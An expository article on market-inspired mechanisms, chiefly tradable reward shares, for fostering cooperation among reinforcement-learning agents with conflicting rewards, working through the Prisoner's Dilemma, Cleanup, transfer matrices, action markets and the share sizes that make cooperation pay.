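# Trading shares in other agents' rewards: market-inspired mechanisms for cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

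## Learning agents with conflicting rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of the agent's rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less in this sum, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

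Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such agents into one environment. If they all receive the same reward, they form a team, and a designer can train them together. Often, however, each agent has its own reward. *Stochastic Market Games* (Schmid, Belzner et al., 2022) gives autonomous driving and factories that serve many customers as examples. Agents in such settings may learn behaviour that leaves them all worse off than they could have been. One proposed remedy, borrowed from the stock market, is to let an agent hold a reward share, which is a claim on a fixed proportion of another agent's reward. *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis et al., 2023) tested this idea on the Prisoner's Dilemma and a small video game called Cleanup.

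### Markov games and the moving target

The usual model for several agents in one environment is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition rule and one reward function per agent. The transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, based on the current state and every agent's action. Each reward function also depends on the state and all agents' actions.

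Agent 1's action can lower agent 2's reward without changing agent 1's own. Economists call this an externality. Schmid and colleagues see it as the main obstacle to cooperation, because an agent gets no feedback about the harm it does to others and has no incentive to consider that harm unless someone compensates the agent.

Most of the experiments on reward shares use independent learning, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own rewards. Q-learning is a simple example. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward it just received and the second term is the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′. This formula doesn't include the other agents, so the learner treats them as part of the environment.

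Treating other agents as part of the environment is convenient because no agent has to know the others' goals. But unlike a wall or other fixed object, the other agents learn and change their behaviour. When a neighbour changes its policy, the estimates an agent formed under the old policy become inaccurate, and the neighbour may well have changed in response to that agent. This problem is called non-stationarity. Small, slow policy updates reduce it but do not remove it.

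Conflicting rewards, as well as the moving target, make selfish learners do badly. Schmid and colleagues trained pairs of independent Q-learners in a two-action game with an adjustable degree of conflict. With no conflict, the two agents only had to pick the same action. As the conflict increased, one of them gained more from a mismatch. They ran 25 trials of 4,000 steps at each setting. The total reward tracked the best attainable total while the conflict was mild, but fell short once the agents' interests had diverged far enough. Both agents were learning at every setting, so the difference must come at least partly from the rewards.

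### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent can gain by acting selfishly, but all are better off if all cooperate than if none does. The standard two-agent case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Police have caught two burglars and question them separately. A burglar who stays silent cooperates with the other; one who admits the crime defects. With the payoffs that Kölle and colleagues use, the rewards are as follows, the row agent's first:

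| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

(Their printed table has −3, 0 in the lower left cell as well. That is evidently a slip, since in their account the burglar who alone admits the crime goes unpunished.)

Cooperating instead of defecting lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2, whatever the other agent does. If the other agent cooperates, the first agent's reward falls from 0 to −1 and the other's rises from −3 to −1. If the other agent defects, the first agent's reward falls from −2 to −3 and the other's rises from −2 to 0. In all four cells, an agent's reward is therefore −2, minus 1 if it cooperates, plus 2 if the other agent does.

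Cooperating therefore always lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2. Welfare, the sum of both rewards, is −4 if neither agent cooperates, −3 if one does and −2 if both do. But an agent that maximises its own reward will defect whatever the other does. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither agent can gain by changing its choice alone.

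With these payoffs, the amount an agent loses by cooperating and the amount the other agent gains don't depend on what the other agent does, which makes the later arithmetic much easier. This isn't true of every Prisoner's Dilemma. If the lone defector earned 0.5 instead of 0, the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but cooperating would lower an agent's own reward by 1.5 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector.

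When agents play many rounds, each can in theory reward cooperation and punish defection, so cooperation may survive. Simple learners seldom achieve this. Schmid and colleagues trained independent Q-learners in 1,000 runs of 4,000 consecutive rounds and found that they were likely to converge on mutual defection. Their explanation is that reciprocity requires an agent to reason about how its own conduct changes the other's, which independent Q-learners do not do. Kölle and colleagues saw the same result with an actor-critic method, which trains a policy alongside an estimate of the policy's return. Their two agents settled at −2 each, worse than the average of −1.5 each that random play would have earned.

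*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines social dilemmas for more than two agents, including in Markov games. The definition uses one set of policies that counts as cooperation and another that counts as defection. An agent must get more reward when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and more than when it cooperates and the others exploit it. Agents must also have a reason to defect, which may be fear (defecting gives more reward than cooperating when few others cooperate) or greed (defecting gives more reward when many others cooperate). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, since defecting gives −2 instead of −3 if the other player defects and 0 instead of −1 if the other player cooperates.

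### Cleanup

An agent can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma by choosing a single action, but in a Markov game it has to learn a course of behaviour that amounts to cooperating. The benefit may arrive much later and somewhere else. Cleanup is a grid-world test with this property.

The map has an apple field on one side and a body of water on the other. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Waste builds up in the water over time. The apples' growth rate falls linearly as waste increases, and is zero above a certain level of waste. Agents can remove waste, but to do so they must leave the apples, which are the only source of reward in the basic game.

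In the version that Hughes and colleagues studied, five agents share the map and each sees only a window around itself. Every episode begins with the waste just above the level at which apples stop growing, so there is nothing to eat, and no reward to earn, until somebody cleans. But if some agents clean, the others earn more by staying in the field.

That is a little different from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting gains an agent 1 whatever the other agent does. Free-riding in Cleanup benefits an agent only if others clean. Hughes and colleagues could not calculate the payoffs from the rules, so they measured them. They took away some agents' ability to clean, gave the rest a small group reward to encourage them to clean, and plotted the rewards of a cleaner and a free-rider against the number of other cleaners. The curves met their definition of a social dilemma. They also call the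 game intertemporal, because over a short enough horizon the best policy is always selfish.

To reach a good outcome, the agents have to settle on a division of labour that none of them individually prefers, and each has to learn that cleaning now leads to apples later. An agent could fail to learn this connection even if it had no incentive to free-ride. Ordinary actor-critic agents did not reach a good collective result in the five-agent game, and it is hard to say how much each problem contributed.

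The experiments with reward shares use smaller maps, of 7×7 and 10×10 cells. The 7×7 map comes from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), which shows two actor-critic agents competing for the same apples, which lowers their combined reward. On this map, one agent starts in the river and the other near the apples. Each can move in four directions, stand still or fire a cleaning beam. The beam clears all the waste above the agent but works only from the river. If the waste spreads too far, the game ends early.

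According to Kölle and colleagues, the river is far enough from the field that an agent that cleans and then walks over is likely to find the game finished before it has picked a single apple. An agent that stays in the river could keep the apples growing, but the other agent would eat them, so the cleaning agent's own reward gives it no reason to clean. Without an additional incentive, the total reward in these runs stayed very low.

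### Earlier markets in machine learning

The idea of using a market to organise learning programs is about forty years old. For most of that time, it was applied to a different problem, that of deciding which steps deserve credit when a long chain of them ends in success.

*Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) describes an early answer, a system of rules of the form "if this condition holds, post that message". Each rule has a numerical strength. When several rules match the current situation, each bids in proportion to its strength and to how specific its condition is, and only the highest bidders act. The algorithm subtracts the bid from the winner's strength and adds it to the strength of the earlier rules whose messages satisfied the winner's condition. For example, a rule with strength 80 that bids an eighth of its strength drops to 70 when it wins, and the 10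 goes to the earlier rules. If its action then brings in a payoff of 40, its strength rises to 110, so next time it will bid 13.75 and the earlier rules will receive more too. Credit moves back along the chain of rules by about one link per repetition. Holland compares each rule to a middleman, who survives only by taking in at least as much as he pays out.

In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler took the market more literally, proposing that programs trade storage, processor time and services with one another, with prices replacing a central scheduler. Of the early proposals, theirs is the closest to later work on conflicting rewards, because they had in mind software that "serves different owners pursuing different goals". However, their programs do not trade claims on one another's success.

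Eric Baum's Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, assigns credit under stricter economic constraints than Holland's system. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, auction the whole environment to one small program at a time. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, acts, keeps any reward that results, and collects the next winner's bid. Everything has an owner, trade is voluntary, and money never appears from nowhere. Baum and Durdanovic thought Holland's system had failed because it lacked these constraints. In his system, several rules are usually active when a payoff arrives, and they split it. Splitting a payoff does not by itself prevent free-riding, because a rule can profit merely by being active at the right moment, even if its action does harm.

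The Hayek machine learned to solve almost all random block-stacking problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods stopped at 8. But the system was hard to reproduce. When Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber rebuilt a later version in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, theirs typically got no further than stacks of 5.

The Hayek machine included a precursor to reward shares. A wealthy program could create a new program, supply its starting capital and then receive part of its profits, typically a tenth, which gave the investor a claim on another agent's returns. This profit sharing seems to have mattered little, since performance hardly changed for any proportion between zero and a quarter.

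None of these systems came with a proof that selfish bidding would benefit the system as a whole. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) gave one for a modified auction. The highest bidder wins the right to act but pays only the second-highest bid. Its profit is the immediate reward, plus the discounted winning bid at the next step, minus the price it paid. If every agent bids the whole system's expected return from its action, assuming the best choices afterwards, then no agent can gain by bidding differently, and the winners' actions form the best policy for the system. Each agent also has an identical copy among the bidders, so the two highest bids at any step are equal. The winner therefore pays its full bid, which is also what the previous winner receives, before discounting.

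Two recent papers continue this line of work. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, propose splitting the environment into many separate goods, so that no agent has to value all of it at once. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, run a Hayek-style economy of language-model agents, each with a narrow role and a short output limit. Their best run scored 57.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 51.9 per cent for a single unrestricted agent using the same model, but their runs averaged only 43.9 per cent.

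Except for Miller and Drexler's proposal, all these markets operate within what is effectively a single learner, dividing one stream of outside reward among its components. Chang and colleagues' proof that selfish bidding maximises the system's return depends on this, because agents with separate rewards have no common return to maximise. Nor can such agents be deleted and replaced when they are unprofitable, as programs are in the Hayek machine. Schmid and colleagues make the same distinction between their work and the earlier systems. Their agents begin with their own goals, and the market is meant to change what each agent stands to gain from how it treats the others.

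## What it means to hold a claim on another agent's return

A reward share is a claim on a fixed proportion of another agent's future rewards, whatever that agent does. If agent 1 holds a 30 per cent share in agent 2 and agent 2 earns 10, agent 1 receives 3 and agent 2 keeps 7. If agent 2 loses 10, agent 1 bears 3 of the loss. If both agents discount the future at the same rate, the share is also a claim on 30 per cent of agent 2's return from the moment agent 1 acquires the share.

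Unlike most company shareholders, an agent that holds a share in another agent's reward has no vote, and it has no control over the other agent's policy. It can only change its own behaviour, and the share gives it a reason to do so, because it now bears part of any loss of reward it causes the other agent.

### The transfer matrix

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) collect all such claims in one table, the transfer matrix. The entry tᵢⱼ, in row i and column j, is the proportion of agent i's reward that goes to agent j. Every entry lies between 0 and 1, and each row sums to one. The diagonal entry tᵢᵢ is agent i's retained share, the part of its own reward that it keeps. After transfers, agent j receives

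r′ⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢⱼ rᵢ

Suppose agent 1 keeps 0.9 of its reward and agent 2 keeps 0.6:

| | To agent 1 | To agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **From agent 1** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **From agent 2** | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If agent 1 earns 10 and agent 2 earns 5, agent 1 ends up with 9 + 2 = 11 and agent 2 with 1 + 3 = 4. The total is 15 before and after the transfers, and it stays the same for any rewards because each row sums to one. The columns need not sum to one. The first column sums to 1.3 because agent 1 has received more in claims than it gave away.

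(Willis and colleagues print the formula as r′ = Tr, which multiplies along the rows. With the numbers above, that gives 9.5 and 7, or 1.5 more than the agents earned. Their formula fits their own definition only with the matrix transposed. The slip makes no difference when the matrix is symmetric.)

The simplest symmetric case is what Willis and colleagues call reward exchange. All n agents keep the same proportion s and divide the rest equally among the others, so that

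r′ᵢ = s rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the other agents' rewards)

Agents can arrive at such a matrix through trades or through a single agreement. In the market that Kölle and colleagues built, each agent starts with 100 per cent of its own reward, and two agents can swap equal proportions if both choose to. Shares therefore always trade one for one, and a swap of 10 per cent leaves each agent with 0.9 of its own reward and 0.1 of the other's. Willis and colleagues instead have the agents sign one agreement before the game begins, in which each gives away part of its future rewards, so no agent has to work out what a share is worth. Their scheme requires binding agreements and a common currency, meaning that one unit of reward has the same value to every agent.

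### An argument in four steps

The case for letting agents trade reward shares rests on four claims:

1. Large enough claims make cooperation pay.
2. Self-interested agents will acquire claims of that size.
3. Learning agents will find both the claims and the cooperation.
4. What serves the claim-holders serves the common interest.

Any of these could be false while the others are true. A designer could impose a transfer matrix that makes cooperation in each agent's interest without showing that the agents would have chosen it themselves. All agents might stand to gain from trading but settle into mutual defection before they discover this. A group of shareholders might cooperate well with one another at the expense of an agent that holds no shares. Kölle and colleagues consider trading the hardest part, because agents need both a fair price and a sequence of trades that leads to a useful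 distribution of shares.

Schmid and colleagues give a general argument for markets. A voluntary trade is a Pareto improvement, meaning it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off, so a series of such trades should move the whole group towards an efficient outcome. They add the condition that the trades do not harm agents outside the deal. The argument also assumes that agents can judge the value of what they are trading. A learner at the start of training cannot yet estimate what a share in another agent's reward is worth, so it may well agree to a trade that leaves it worse off.

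### Adding a market to a Markov game

Schmid and colleagues define a stochastic market game as a tuple (G, A₁ᵐ, …, A_Nᵐ, M), where G is an ordinary Markov game with N agents, Aᵢᵐ is the set of market actions open to agent i, and M is the market function. This function takes the current state and every agent's market action and reward, and returns a new list of rewards.

At each step, every agent chooses both an ordinary action and a market action. The environment moves to its next state and computes the rewards. The market function then identifies matching offers, calculates who owes what to whom, and adjusts the rewards. Each agent trains on its adjusted reward with the same algorithm it would use without a market.

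Two tables hold the offers made at each step, one for selling and one for buying. A trade takes place when agent j offers to sell to agent i and agent i offers to buy from agent j. This rule comes from the text accompanying the pseudocode. The printed pseudocode compares the same entry in both tables, which would wrongly match an agent's offer to sell with its own offer to buy. A third table, the balance sheet, is part of the state and records the claims and debts that build up between each pair of agents during an episode. The environment enforces every deal, so no agent can break a contract.

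The model covers two kinds of market. In the shareholder market, which Schmid and colleagues also call unconditional, an offer is a yes or no to buying or selling a share. After the sale, the buyer receives a dividend and owes no particular behaviour in return. A share can have a purchase price, but they consider this optional because an agent with a lot at stake will give shares away to win others over. In a conditional market, the payment depends on an event, a state or another agent's behaviour. Their example is the action market, in which one agent offers to pay another for taking a specific action.

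If agents could make offers to all the others at once, the number of possible actions would grow exponentially with the number of agents. Schmid and colleagues therefore limit each agent to one offer per step. In the action market, the offer names one other agent and one action. Writing |Aᵉ| for the number of ordinary actions, the total number of choices is

|A| = |Aᵉ| + (N − 1) × |Aᵉ| × |Aᵉ|

The first term counts the actions without an offer, and the second combines each action with every possible offer. In the shareholder market, an agent either buys or sells. A selling offer has no named recipient, so a seller accepts whoever wants to buy. The formula is

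|A| = |Aᵉ| × 2 × N

With five ordinary actions and 16 agents, each agent has 380 choices in the action market and 160 in the shareholder market. A larger set of choices takes longer to explore, so shares have a practical advantage in bigger groups.

### Paying for actions

The action market came first. *Action Markets in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, 2018) introduced it with an example in which two agents race for a coin worth 1 to the first agent and 2 to the second. Each has an even chance of getting the coin, so their expected rewards are 0.5 and 1. If the second agent pays the first 1 to step back, each ends up with 1, and the total expected reward rises from 1.5 to 2.

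A payment takes place if the other agent takes the named action in the same time step as the offer. Agent 1's reward is then

r₁ = R₁ + p₂δ₂₁ − p₁δ₁₂

Here R₁ is agent 1's reward from the environment and p₁ is the price it offers. δ₁₂ equals 1 if agent 2 took the action that agent 1 named, and 0 otherwise. The remaining term is the corresponding payment from agent 2 to agent 1. Agent 2 accepts an offer by taking the named action, with no separate acceptance step, so it may be paid for something it would have done anyway.

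The first experiment in the 2018 paper used a two-action game in which selfish play gives each agent 0.5. If agent 2 switches to its other action, agent 1 earns 4 and agent 2 earns nothing. If agent 1 pays agent 2 a fixed price of 1 to switch, agent 1 keeps 3 and agent 2 gets 1, so both do better than under selfish play. In 100 runs of 2,500 steps, Q-learners that could not trade mostly chose the selfish actions. Those that could trade lost reward for about 1,000 steps and then improved steadily.

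The second experiment used the Coin Game, a grid world in which each agent has its own colour. An agent gets a reward of 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is another agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. The experimenters set a price of 1.25 for moving away from the coin, which is more than the taker would gain and less than the owner would lose. An agent could spend at most 2.5 per coin. Total reward rose only when agents could trade, both with two agents (80 runs) and with four (10 runs). The number of trades climbed quickly and then slowly declined. Schmid and colleagues suspect that agents began withholding offers because the other agent might move away without one.

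*Stochastic Market Games* repeated the test in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in the game with adjustable conflict. In the latter, learners with an action market earned a total reward at or near the best attainable at every level of conflict, including the levels where learners without a market had fallen short.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learners consistently reached mutual cooperation after about 500 rounds, but only with a negative price, which the experimenters set at −1.9.

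A negative price reverses the payment. If p₁ is −1.9 in the formula above, agent 1 collects 1.9 from agent 2 whenever agent 2 takes the action that agent 1 named. When agent 1 names defection, the payment works as a fine. In the earlier table, an agent gains 1 by defecting, so a fine of 1.9 leaves it with a net loss of 0.9.

The timing of offers may explain why positive prices did not help. An agent that drops a positive offer saves the price without affecting what the other agent does in that step, so it always has an incentive to stop paying. At a negative price, naming an action costs nothing and may bring in 1.9. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the same incentive exists in the 2018 two-action game, where a positive price did help.

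The rules also let agents fine cooperation. An agent facing a reliable cooperator can collect 1.9 by naming cooperation as the action to be fined, and once agents are paying fines for cooperating, they have even more reason to defect. Under the rules as written, a single round has no equilibrium in which both agents are certain to cooperate. Schmid and colleagues do not explain why their learners settled on cooperation anyway.

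These results are not evidence for reward shares, because the agents in these two-player games could trade only actions, at a price the experimenters had chosen. A fine for defection identifies the behaviour to avoid, whereas an agent that holds a share has to discover which behaviour raises the other agent's reward. Schmid and colleagues tested the shareholder market only in larger games.

### Dividends that cover gains but not losses

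Even the shareholder market may not trade in reward shares as defined above. Schmid and colleagues write that a share lets its holder take part in the other agent's return by "a fixed dividend d", but they do not specify whether d is a proportion of the other agent's reward or a fixed sum. A fixed sum would make the claim more like a bond than a share. If the holder received, say, 0.2 each time the other agent earned something, it would gain nothing extra when the other earned 5 instead of 1. It would then have a reason to help the other agent earn often, but not to help it earn more each time.

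Their rule for unpaid debts is weak evidence that the claim is to a fixed sum. An agent can always pay a tenth of its positive rewards, but it may be unable to pay 0.2 if it earned nothing that step. The evidence is weak because the balance sheet is also used for the action market, where prices are fixed amounts, so the rule may be needed only there.

By default, an agent pays what it owes only if it is solvent, meaning it has just earned a positive reward. Otherwise the debt stays on the balance sheet until the agent next earns something, and some debts remain unpaid when the episode ends. An optional setting lets agents pay even when their reward is zero or negative.

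In the Prisoner's Dilemma table in the previous section, no reward is above zero, so under the default rule no agent would pay a dividend, however many shares the others held, and defection would remain the best choice. Adding 3 to every payoff makes dividends possible. Mutual cooperation then gives each agent 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other agent gets 0.

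Adding a constant to all payoffs does not change which action is better for any agent. According to Willis and colleagues, it also does not change the self-interest level, the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation is still every agent's best choice. But under the default rule, the constant determines whether the market has any effect.

Whether a share covers losses also matters when only some rewards are negative. Suppose an agent in the Coin Game keeps all of its own reward and holds half of the other agent's. If the share covers losses, the agent gains nothing by taking the other agent's coin, because it earns 1 for the coin and loses 1, half of the other agent's loss of 2. If the share covers only gains, it still gains 1, as it would with no share. A share that covers only gains therefore gives its holder a reason to help the other agent earn more, but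 no reason to avoid inflicting losses on it. The difference disappears in Cleanup, because the basic game has no negative rewards and a free-rider harms the other agents only by leaving them fewer apples.

### Gifts, contracts and other transfers

Several other mechanisms make an agent's reward depend on how it treats other agents. They differ in who provides the reward, what triggers the transfer and whether the recipient can refuse it.

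| Mechanism | Who pays | What triggers payment | Can the recipient refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward share | The agent that earned the reward | Any reward | Yes, but only at the time of the trade |
| Offer in an action market | The agent that made the offer | The other agent takes the named action | Only by taking a different action |
| Gift | The giver | The giver's decision at that step | No |
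| Learned incentive payment | Usually the giver, though accounts differ | A function of the other agents' actions | No |
| Contract on actions | The party named in the contract | The agreed behaviour | Yes, by not signing |
| Team reward | Every agent, into a common pool | Any reward | No |
| Built-in altruism | Nobody | No payment takes place | There is nothing to refuse |

In 2020, Andrei Lupu and Doina Precup proposed gifting, which adds an action that lets one agent give reward to another. Schmid and colleagues distinguish gifting from a market because it has no offers to buy and sell. A giver can also stop at any time, so an agent that cleans the river in Cleanup might receive only one gift for it, whereas with a share in the apple-picker's reward, it would keep receiving part of that reward.

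*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), which supplied the small Cleanup map, introduced a method called LIO. Each agent has a second neural network that sets rewards for the others. According to Kölle and colleagues, the agent trains this network to increase its own reward from the environment, accounting for how the rewards it gives will change the other agents' policies. Those rewards are not actions, so they do not add to the actions the agent has to explore. But unlike independent learners, an agent using LIO needs to know a good deal about how the others learn.

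Accounts differ on whether LIO subtracts the incentive an agent gives from that agent's own reward. Willis and colleagues class LIO among the methods that transfer reward from one agent to another without changing the total. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) gives a payoff table for LIO that adds the incentive to the recipient's reward and subtracts nothing from the giver's. On that reading, the agents would train on more reward than the environment supplied.

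Formal contracts are closer to what people normally call a deal. Christoffersen and colleagues (2022) extended Markov games with contracts under which one agent can pay another to behave in an agreed way. Willis and colleagues object that contracts on actions are burdensome, because the parties may have to decide which agreement they would accept for every combination of actions in every state. A reward share has only one term, the proportion, and nobody has to observe the other agent's behaviour or judge whether it complied.

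The disadvantage is that a share is much less precise than a contract. In Cleanup, a contract can reward an agent only for removing waste, whereas an agent that holds a share of the apple-picker's reward receives that share whether or not it cleans. It receives more if it cleans, because more apples grow, but it has to learn this connection for itself.

Team reward uses the same arithmetic as reward shares, with every entry in the transfer matrix set to 1/n, so each agent receives the average reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, when only one agent defects, its reward of 0 and the cooperator's reward of −3 both become −1.5. Unlike with reward shares, a designer imposes this division and the agents cannot opt out. An experiment with team reward can therefore show that large claims change behaviour, but not that agents would acquire them.

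Built-in altruism can look just like a reward share to a learning algorithm. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, start from the formula

u = α × (own reward) + (1 − α) × (other's reward)

and add a preference for equal outcomes. For two agents with the same α, this first formula is identical to reward exchange with a retained share of α, so both agents would train on exactly the same numbers. But no reward changes hands. An altruistic agent that cleans the river while another eats the apples has still earned nothing from the environment.

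It is harder to explain why a self-interested agent would become altruistic than why it would give away a share of its reward. Willis and colleagues point out that altruistic preferences may not be rational to adopt, and that work on them often doesn't explain where the additional reward comes from. Becoming altruistic gives agent 1 a new reason to help agent 2, whereas giving agent 2 a share of agent 1's reward gives agent 2 a new reason to help agent 1. A purely selfish agent could therefore profit from giving a share away.

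### Payments when rewards change

Altmann and colleagues point out that payments of a fixed size can stop working when the scale of the rewards changes. One of their examples is MATE, in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x to acknowledge cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, x has to be at least 1 for cooperation to be worthwhile. If every payoff is multiplied by 10, x has to be at least 10, although the agents face the same dilemma.

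Their alternative, DRIVE, calculates the payment from the rewards themselves. An agent whose latest reward was at least as good as it expected sends that reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts it from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. With two agents, DRIVE then adds the difference to the first agent's reward and subtracts it from the neighbour's. If one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator, it reports 0 while the cooperator averages −3. The difference of −3 swaps their payoffs, leaving the defector with −3 and the cooperator with 0. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other agent does.

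Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game and Harvest, a game in which 12 agents can exhaust a supply of apples. When rewards stayed constant, MATE did about as well as DRIVE in the larger games. When they gradually raised the rewards, let them decay or increased them in steps, DRIVE's results hardly changed. MATE lost much of its cooperation in every case except Harvest with gradually rising rewards, and LIO lost much of its cooperation in every game except the four-agent Coin Game. DRIVE did worse only when a fourth pattern of change brought the rewards close to zero, and it recovered afterwards.

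DRIVE depends on honest messages, because an agent that sends back a false difference can penalise a neighbour that has done nothing wrong. A shareholder market doesn't need these messages, because the market function reads each agent's reward directly from the environment.

Reward shares also need no special mechanism to cope with a change of scale. If every reward grows tenfold, so does every dividend, and a proportion that made cooperation worthwhile before the change still does so afterwards. But if the dividend in *Stochastic Market Games* is a fixed sum rather than a proportion, the experimenters would have to reset it whenever the scale of the rewards changed, as they would the value of a MATE token.

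## How large a claim makes cooperation pay

The argument's first claim is that large enough shares make cooperation each agent's best choice. Simple algebra confirms this for the Prisoner's Dilemma and gives the share size needed.

### The threshold for two agents

Suppose agent 1 has sold a share m of its reward to agent 2 and holds a share n of agent 2's reward. (Outside this two-agent case, n is the number of agents.) Agent 1 then receives

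(1 − m) r₁ + n r₂

With the payoffs that Kölle and colleagues use, cooperating lowers r₁ by 1 and raises r₂ by 2, whatever agent 2 does. Agent 1 now bears only 1 − m of the loss, and it collects n for each unit that agent 2 gains. Cooperating therefore changes what agent 1 receives by

−(1 − m) + 2n = m + 2n − 1

Agent 1 does better by cooperating if m + 2n exceeds 1, and agent 2 does better by cooperating if n + 2m exceeds 1. An agent that has sold part of its own reward loses less by cooperating, and if it holds part of the other's reward, it also shares in the benefit. A share held counts twice as much as an equal share sold because cooperating gives the other agent twice what the cooperator loses.

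Kölle and colleagues get the same expressions from a simple model of learning. Each agent cooperates with some probability and adjusts that probability in whichever direction raises its expected return. Agent 1's adjustment is proportional to m + 2n − 1. It does not depend on the other agent's probability of cooperating, so above the threshold an agent moves towards cooperation even if the other always defects.

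If the agents swap equal proportions, both conditions require that proportion to be more than a third. Unequal swaps can work too. If agent 1 gives 20 per cent of its reward for 70 per cent of agent 2's, m + 2n is 1.6 and n + 2m is 1.1, so both agents cooperate. But adding the two conditions gives 3(m + n) > 2, so the two shares must total more than two-thirds. An equal swap of just over a third each therefore gets both agents to cooperate with the least trading.

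| Arrangement | m | n | Agent 1's gain from cooperating | Agent 2's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shares | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Swap of 10 per cent | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Swap of a third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap of 50 per cent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Complete swap | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent 1 sells everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After a 50 per cent swap, the rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma become:

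| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Agent defects** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Each agent now receives half of the total, so it gains from anything that raises welfare and loses from anything that lowers it.

A complete swap gives a stronger incentive to cooperate, since each agent receives the other's whole reward and none of its own. But it can also lead agents to take actions that lower their total welfare. Suppose another action reduces an agent's own reward by 3 and raises the other agent's by 2. Neither agent would take it after a 50 per cent swap, but both would after any swap of more than 60 per cent, because each would then give too little weight to its own losses.

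In the last row of the first table, agent 1 sells its whole reward and gets no share of agent 2's in return. Agent 2 then receives everything the two agents earn and gains 1 by cooperating. Agent 1 receives nothing whatever happens, so it is indifferent. Selling alone cannot make an agent prefer to cooperate, because m cannot exceed 1. If agent 1 also held 1 per cent of agent 2's reward, it would gain 0.02 by cooperating. A perfectly rational agent would then cooperate, but a learner might not detect so small a difference amid its own random exploration.

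### Self-interest levels

Willis and colleagues use thresholds of this kind to measure how hard it is to get agents to cooperate in a given game. Their definition of a social dilemma is narrower than the one by Hughes and colleagues. Each agent chooses between cooperating and defecting, and cooperating must raise welfare whatever the other agents do. Everyone must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An agent must also gain by defecting, either whatever the others choose (a strict dilemma) or only against some of their choices (a partial dilemma).

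A dilemma counts as resolved here when cooperation is dominant, meaning it is an agent's best choice whatever the others do. Under reward exchange, where all agents keep the same proportion of their own rewards, the symmetrical self-interest level, s*, is the largest proportion they can keep that resolves the dilemma. At exactly s*, an agent can be indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so agents should keep slightly less to be safe.

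Every dilemma that fits this definition has such a level, and it is at least 1/n. Under team reward, where each agent retains a share of exactly 1/n, every agent receives the average reward, and cooperating always raises that average because it raises welfare.

Willis and colleagues calculate the level for three standard games. The columns in the middle give an agent's reward for each combination of choices:

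| Game | Both cooperate | Only this agent cooperates | Only this agent defects | Both defect | s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 |

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 3. If each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and gives the rest to the other, an agent gains by cooperating when 3(1 − s) is more than s, which means s must be below three-quarters. With the payoffs used by Kölle and colleagues, where cooperating raises the other's reward by only 2, s must be below two-thirds.

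Chicken and Stag Hunt are partial dilemmas. In Chicken, an agent is tempted to defect only if the other cooperates, and defecting then raises its own reward by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. In Stag Hunt, an agent is tempted only if the other defects, and cooperating then lowers its own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 2. The level is two-thirds in both games because it depends on the ratio of these two amounts in the worst case. That is why both require larger transfers than this Prisoner's Dilemma, even though defection benefits an agent less often in them.

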